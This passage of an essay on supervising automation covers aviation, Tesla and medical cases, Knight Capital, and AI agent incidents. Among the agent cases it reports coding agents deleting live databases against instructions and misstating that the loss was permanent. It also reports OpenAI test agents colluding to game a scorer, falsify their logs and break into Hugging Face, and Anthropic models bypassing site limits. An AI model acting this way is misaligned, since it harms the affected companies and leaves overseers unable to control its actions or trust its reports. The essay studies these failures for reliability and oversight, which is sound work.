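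Operators who supervise automation can make mistakes because of mode confusion, automation bias or loss of skill, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Suppose an operator can fill a tank automatically or by hand. In mode confusion, the operator thinks automatic filling is on when a colleague has switched it off. In automation bias, the operator trusts a reading of "60% full" while liquid runs down the outside of the tank. In loss of skill, the operator notices the overflow and takes over, but closes the wrong valve after five years without practice. A clearer display would help with mode confusion, but the operator would still need practice to close the right valve, and that practice wouldn't teach them to doubt a plausible reading.

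### Air France 447

The crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, involved elements of all of these. This account comes from the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed.

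| Time after autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The automatic thrust control also disconnects. The left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions the change in the flight controls. |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again. |
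| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid and the stall warning starts again. |
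| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but they stopped doing so when they rejected the conflicting speed readings. The loss of speed readings was temporary and need not have been dangerous. The remaining automation kept the aircraft nearly level, so the pilot needed only moderate inputs, mostly to stop it from rolling. Instead, he made it climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which slowed it down.

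Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall. The BEA thinks the pilot may have mistaken the shaking and the noise of the air for signs of flying too fast, or believed that the aircraft could not stall. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, which may have made the stall warning harder to take in. The computers had detected the conflict between the speed readings, but the messages on the screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

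The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to point the nose, made things worse. The bars disappeared and came back in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither copilot called out the change, and the BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot. If so, he was confused about the mode and trusted the guidance too much. The stall warning was also misleading because it stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when he did the right thing.

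The copilots had never properly learned the skill they needed, so "loss of skill" only partly describes the problem. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and airline pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude. Total flying experience didn't make up for this. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours, but his 346 hours in the previous six months included only 15 take-offs and 18 landings.

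Other crews who received stall warnings after losing their speed readings had also tended to dismiss the warnings as false, and the BEA did not treat this crew as unusually bad. The accident, like the pilots' response to MCAS on the 737 MAX, cast doubt on an assumption about how crews in general would respond.

### What the 2013 working group found

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 incident reports from pilots and others. The working group, which included the FAA, manufacturers and airlines, also used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. The last column below shows the number of accidents that each percentage implies.

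| Factor | Share of accidents | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Error in flying by hand | Over 60% | At least 16 |
| Poor coordination within the crew | Over 60% | At least 16 |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% | At least 14 |
| Wrong mode selected | 27% | 7 |
| Overconfidence in the automation | About 25% | 6 or 7 |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% | 4 |

An accident can have several factors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, so the shares don't apply to aviation accidents in general. The group's categories also depend on what the original investigators wrote down. Still, errors in flying by hand were far more common than malfunctions, which fits Bainbridge's account.

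The same data show how often pilots prevent accidents. Malfunctions occurred on 20% of the ordinary flights and in more than half of the major incidents, which the crews handled. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally programmed it. Counting only accidents therefore makes human supervision look worse than it is, because successful rescues seldom leave a record.

Evidence for a general loss of skill was weaker. Nearly every group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying, but few could support it with data, because airlines don't usually measure these skills. When crews broke off a badly aligned or badly timed approach and climbed away, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98% of the time. Crews seldom perform this manoeuvre, which suggests that lack of practice contributed.

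The working group recommended giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and making modes simpler, with better feedback. ACT ARC (2017), an FAA advisory committee on airline training, added that airlines should have procedures for when automation disconnects unexpectedly.

### What trained components change

Pilots can at least learn the rules of a conventional autopilot, because it has a limited number of modes and the cockpit displays show which one is active. There is no comparable list of the conditions under which a trained component will fail. Missy Cummings notes in IEEE Spectrum that the time of day can greatly change how a self-driving car handles a familiar road, possibly because the sun is at a different angle. A driver who has used the car on that road every morning for a month may have learned little about how it will behave there in the evening.

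A language model can write fluently even when it is wrong, so readers can't rely on fluency to detect errors. As a system improves, its supervisor finds errors to correct less often.

A more reliable agent can still be safer overall, even if its supervisor grows used to success and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong and its supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of jobs end up wrong. A better agent gets only 1% wrong, but its supervisor catches just 30% of the mistakes, so 0.7% of jobs end up wrong. The danger is that people assessing the better agent's safety may assume the supervisor still catches 80%. They would then predict an error rate of 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of 3.5.

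### Drivers supervising Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed to keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

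| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes it analyzed for visibility, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had all satisfied Tesla's system for checking that they were paying attention.

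Drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never entered the data, much like the pilots whose rescues went unrecorded, so the 82% can't be read as the share of hazards that drivers miss. The investigation also can't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The data do show that having hands on the wheel was poor evidence that a driver was watching the road, as one would expect from Bainbridge's operators, who could copy down numbers without noticing them. The safety driver in the Tempe crash was likewise in her seat but looking down.

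The 111 crashes in the last row are examples of mode confusion on the road. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 crashes NHTSA examined most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. Competing systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. This weakness came from conventional design choices, so even a perfect trained component would not have removed it.

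In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

Later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also requires an attentive driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. The system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In July 2026, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)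 that the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene.

A driver can usually see fog or glare, but not whether the software has lost track of the car ahead. That makes taking over harder than it was on Air France 447, where the autopilot at least disconnected.

A separate inquiry into traffic violations, such as running red lights, began in October 2025. It covers 2.88 million cars, and the initial count was 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026).

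It is still difficult to determine what caused an individual crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these cases. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden the system. A crash report that lists the system as "engaged" therefore doesn't establish that the software, or poor supervision of it, caused the crash.

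### Doctors who work with AI

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice, although all 44 had been taught to evaluate AI output critically.

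The trial was small and had no group without AI. Some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. But a doctor who checked every recommendation perfectly would have been affected much less.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for loss of skill among doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations that doctors still did without the software with examinations from the three months before it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it.

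The fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study was observational, so something other than the doctors' skills may have changed. The clinics did many more examinations in the later period, 1,382 in total, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is lower than before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the software helps at all, the lower rate may mean that adenomas had become rarer among the patients or that working conditions had got worse. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have become less attentive when the software was off. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test both groups without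 it.

Human checking can still work well. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI support found a larger share of cancers than radiologists without it. They examined images as a normal part of their work and did not have to take over within seconds. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

### Approving what agents do

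Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. Users may have approved carelessly, or they may have checked each request and found nearly all of them harmless. To find out which, researchers would have to insert some harmful requests and measure how often users approved them.

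Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible use of their time, since a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands will probably stop reading them. But Bainbridge thought people are bad at watching for rare mistakes, and *AI and the ironies of automation* also applies her argument to office work.

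Taking over from an AI agent could be harder still. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers a proposal to let agents respond first when a company's computer systems fail, and to call a person only if the agents get stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but worries about those in which a person gets involved only after an agent has tried several repairs and each has made the problem worse. That person has to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, possibly while the agent is still making changes.

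This is a prediction, but Bainbridge described a similar problem in conventional plants, where automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A log of every change and a switch that reliably stops the agent would help, but they would not give the person the 15 to 30 minutes that plant operators used to take to get a feel for the process.

### Removing the handover

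One option is to stop relying on a person to supervise or take over. This removes the risk of handing control to an inattentive driver, and Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that it can work on city streets. It also fits Bainbridge's view that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response.

The automation must then detect when it has reached its limits and get to a safe state by itself. Unlike a metro train, a car can't always do this by stopping. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car hit it, injuring passengers in both. The car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 moved when it should have stayed still. Even a stop that harms nobody directly can block an ambulance, and Cummings describes 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection to the remote centre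 and caused a huge traffic jam. Removing an airliner's pilots would require automation that can land it safely after almost any failure.

Driverless cars also still need people, who now work from a remote centre. These remote workers have more time than a driver with two seconds to brake, but they know less about the scene and can make mistakes. One wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

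The number of people required depends on how many requests arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every ten hours. That is 100 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. If a power cut means every car needs help once every ten minutes, answering the 6,000 requests an hour takes 200 people. A company that can't keep 200 people on standby needs cars that can wait safely for help or get out of the way by themselves.

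## Accidents caused by fast-acting software and AI agents

Unlike a driverless car that waits safely for help, trading programs and AI agents often don't give people time to act, because they can do a lot of damage before anybody looks at them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents should be expected in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and leave no time to intervene.

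### Perrow and his critics

Interactions are complex, in Perrow's sense, if parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A system is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little room to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff can usually take a few days to fix a timetabling error. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small faults can combine and spread before anyone understands them.

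Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but it appeared closed in the control room because the indicator light showed only the command sent to the valve. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. In this view, extra safety devices are only a partial remedy because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

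The theory is hard to test because complexity and coupling have no agreed measure, so people can easily label a system complex just because it has had a strange accident. Perrow also classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and the fatal accident rate of jets has since fallen greatly. The theory predicts no particular rate, so this fall doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that the unavoidable share of accidents can be very small.

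Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a crowded deck. Crews train constantly, several people watch each critical step, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt operations.

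These researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show how often others with the same habits have accidents. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the handling of US nuclear weapons, which also appeared to have an excellent safety record, and found a long series of near misses. The habits also depend on people having time to intervene, as a sailor does when waving off a landing jet, and a program that finishes in nine seconds is too fast for that.

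Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a company, has to keep a process within limits, such as a pressure below 12 bar. To do this, it needs feedback about the process, a correct picture of its state and some means of changing it. An accident happens when nobody set the necessary limit or when the controls failed to enforce it, which can happen even when all the parts work.

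This is more useful to an engineer than Perrow's theory because it points to a specific missing control. But in hindsight, people can count too many controls as missing, just as they can with requirements.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a fault in conventional software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, described the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

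Knight's software split large customer orders into small ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was meant to stop once the small orders added up to the large one. In 2005, programmers moved the code that kept count to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The move broke the automatic stop, but this did no harm while Power Peg was off.

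In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag on orders that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent small orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

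Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too.

Perrow's theory fits how changes made in 2003, 2005 and 2012, each harmless by itself, combined. The Berkeley researchers would probably point to the unread emails and the missing second check. But Leveson's view best explains the size of the loss. Power Peg had lost its feedback, and no automatic control capped the total. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the software did not block orders that exceeded it. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that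 pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within about a second, whatever had started it.

Investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and it merged with a rival the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies, although he had told it repeatedly to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin recovered the data with an ordinary rollback.

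Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, as software companies have done for decades. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was a limit in Leveson's sense, but it existed only as text that the agent read, and the agent still had permission to delete the database.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login credential did not match. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The deletion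 took about nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent had found another credential on the user's computer, and that Railway's system treated the request like any other from an authorised user. The request went through without a confirmation step. The backups that PocketOS could see were on the same volume and were deleted too.

Jeremy Crane, who runs PocketOS, described 30 hours of disruption and at first reported losing three months of reservations. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to Crane. Most of the 30 hours therefore seem to have been spent finding out that the data could be recovered. Railway already delayed most deletions, but the agent had used an older route that had no delay. Railway has since added one to that route.

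Afterwards the agent wrote a confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and Crane published it. This explanation is plausible, but the logs are better evidence than a language model's account of its own mistake. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

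In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures skill at attacking software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The benchmark's developers had not noticed that some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and discovered how to message each other.

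| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent with an impossible task posts the first message. More than 50 agents join within hours and work out how to produce a flag without doing the task. |
| 9 to 10 July | Agents coordinate projects to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. |
| 11 July | One of these projects turns into the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 12 to 13 July | Many runs end, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity falls. |

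About 1,200 agents used the message board over these days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to reject a flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI had apparently not switched on any such check, so the agents did not need the attack even to cheat.

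Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the falsifications the team saw were easy-to-notice tests. The agents aimed them mostly at the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

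METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the questions and the period to be covered, which excluded the later compromise of its own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It could also remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and one of the models they used had played a minor part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

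Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not check it. An air accident investigator would not accept these terms, but the investigation is still much better than no outside account.

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had gained access to real systems during security tests. Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that three companies were affected.

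Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described a milder set of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

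Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and considers them much less serious than those from the security tests. It has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cases are relevant here because some came from ordinary internal use, where nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

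### Old causes and a new one

Most of what went wrong in these accidents would be familiar to anyone who has investigated conventional software.

| Accident | Excess access | Could the damage be undone? | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Could trade far beyond the account's limit | No | Staff missed 97 emails, and trading went on for 45 minutes |
| Replit, 2025 | Could delete live data during a freeze | Yes, by rollback | After the deletion |
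| PocketOS, 2026 | One credential covered live data and backups | Yes, from another site | After the deletion |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents could reach each other and outside systems | Not for data already taken | After days, though similar message boards had existed since May |

Excess access is the clearest common cause. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account. Separate software that the agent cannot switch off must enforce these restrictions. A limit on Knight's positions would have worked this way.

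Slow detection is an equally old problem. The May date in the last row comes from an OpenAI talk that Greenblatt cites. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that soon after the Hugging Face attack, AI developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Faster detection would have helped at Hugging Face and at Knight, but it could not have saved the PocketOS database. An action that takes nine seconds has to be prevented by a limit, slowed by a delay, or undone from a backup. Asking a person to approve each step offers little security if that person approves nearly everything.

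Conventional software rarely looks for another way around an obstacle. A maintenance script that has the wrong credential stops with an error message and someone has to fix the problem, which is inconvenient but safe. The PocketOS agent found a different credential and carried on. At OpenAI, agents given impossible tasks did not simply fail. Hochstein points out that people would call a colleague unreasonable for breaking through internal security to get a job done, and that agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody would expect.

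This makes the old lapses more dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the possible routes around a restriction are open by mistake. A script that tries one route gets through 1% of the time. An agent that tries 100 routes, if they are independent of each other, finds at least one open with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

When agents share what they find, only one of them needs to find a way around a restriction. A restriction that has worked for years against conventional software may therefore be likely to fail against agents, and no one could tell this from its long record.

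People also look for ways round obstacles, and organisations have always had to allow for it. But a person usually tries a few routes, tires of it and worries about getting into trouble. An agent combines some of a person's inventiveness with the speed of a trading program, and a company can run thousands of copies of it.

### Engineering lapses or misdirected goals?

Two readings of these events are in circulation. On one, they are ordinary engineering lapses, and better permissions, backups and tests would have prevented them. On the other, the agents were pursuing the wrong goal. They worked towards a passing score or a finished job in ways that the people who set the task would have forbidden. (A "goal" here is just the result that the behaviour steers towards. It implies nothing about wishes or feelings.)

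The first reading has considerable support. OpenAI told the agents to hack and gave many of them tasks that nobody could complete. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, cites the report's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit as intended. The commenter argues that impossible tasks are a standard way of provoking this kind of cheating, and wants the benchmark withdrawn. The PocketOS deletion also looks more like a wrong guess than a wrong goal, if the agent's own explanation is right. In Leveson's terms, the agent had an incorrect model of what it was controlling.

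But the lapses explain only why the agents were able to break in, not why they did. METR found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Refusing was possible, since one agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Well over half of the agents that used the message board took part, so joining was not a rare glitch among them. However, the agents influenced each other, so they do not count as 700 independent cases.

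The instruction to hack can't be the whole explanation either, because some of Anthropic's cases occurred during ordinary internal use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A single careless test would probably have caused fewer incidents at fewer companies.

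This evidence supports the view that current agents sometimes treat a restriction as part of the problem to solve, and training that rewards completed tasks could well produce that habit. It does not support the strongest version of the second reading, because the agents seldom tried to deceive people and the investigators describe nothing that looks like a lasting aim beyond the task.

Researchers could help separate the two readings by running the same agents on only solvable tasks, and then on impossible ones with a clear option to report that a task is impossible. If the cheating disappeared, the faulty benchmark would be mostly to blame. The investigators could not try this with the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

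Both readings support tighter permissions and tested backups for anyone running agents now, but they differ on whether these measures are enough. If lapses are the only problem, each repair permanently removes a cause, as Airbus's repair of the A320 software did. If agents keep searching for routes, each repair leaves the others open, and only a change in training would reduce the number of attempts.

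### What incident collections can support

Collections of AI incidents, like other incident reports, are better evidence of causes than of frequency. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from press reports, had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. Only one of five recent entries on its front page that month described a system that failed, a medical note-taking program that recorded illegal drug use the patient had never mentioned. Of the other four, two were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track people they knew, one was about fake nude images, and one was about a knife attack that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT.

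Most of these entries thus concern misuse, which is serious but not a failure in the reliability engineering sense. New entries can also describe old events; a local news report on one of the two police officers dates from 2022. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the database at 1,140 incidents in 2025, and by late July 2026 it held 1,597. That is a 40% rise, but agents had also become far more widely used, and journalists more interested in them, so the failure rate could have gone up or down.

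The OECD runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents that added about 330 reports a month in 2025. Its machine-written entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists the loss of all backups and significant data loss. But Railway recovered the data from a backup, so a count of severe losses based on such entries would wrongly include this one.

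Exposure figures are rare, but Anthropic's July disclosure provides one. The company searched more than 141,000 records from its security tests, and three companies were affected, or about one for every 47,000 records. This is not a failure rate for agents in general, because several runs may have reached the same company, many runs may have had no internet connection, and a security test is an unusual job.

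Companies see far more AI incidents than the public does. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users of AI underreport them. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured one part of this gap. It matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's main SEC filings from the following 12 months.

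| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The searches seem to have missed little, since the researchers read all the filings for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found none they had overlooked. The incidents that appeared in filings tended to involve money or legal proceedings. General Motors reported costs of about $478 million connected with Cruise, and the property company Zillow reported about $304 million. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to appear than minor ones, but with only seven disclosures, the study was unlikely to detect a difference.

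Chincholikar and Chawla's study shows that nobody could reconstruct the record of AI incidents from company filings, but not that companies illegally concealed 98% of their AI failures. They don't claim that any company broke the rules. US law requires companies to tell investors what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and a wrong answer from a chatbot seldom matters much to the value of Alphabet. The sample also starts from incidents that had already reached the press, so it leaves out failures that stayed inside a company. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307.

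### Duties to report

Airlines and medical device makers report failures to a regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes calls for a similar national database of AI incidents. As of September 2026, Merken and Scarcella found no federal law that generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Other laws cover some of the consequences. Listed companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no loss to investors, may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

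California officials judged that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that companies also report near misses and incidents during training and internal use, and that outsiders investigate the serious ones. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

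Matias and Zhang argue that rules for the largest developers would still miss a lot, because anyone can run an agent on a freely available model. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. No developer watches what these agents do, so someone else would have to collect the reports.

Reports of near misses would be valuable, as they have been in aviation. But GovAI's seven main recommendations don't include having companies publish how many tasks their agents attempt, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

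## What testing and certification can show

A long run without failures puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, so the number of tasks attempted is useful even if none of them failed. For the most critical systems, though, no practical run is long enough to show that the failure rate is acceptably low. For conventional software, regulators therefore rely on other evidence of safety, much of which is weaker or missing for trained components.

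### How much testing is enough

Suppose a system runs for $n$ hours without failing. If its true failure rate is $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The factor of 3 gives 95% confidence and rises to 4.6 for 99%. The rule also works for demands, so a shutdown system needs about 3,000 correct responses in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

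Aviation's target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour, and confirming it takes three billion hours without a failure. All the jets in Boeing's statistics flew 1.969 billion hours from 1959 to 2025, which would not quite be enough even if a particular failure had never happened on any of them.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a hypothetical system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is about one failure in ten billion hours, a tenth of the rate the aviation target allows.

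| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

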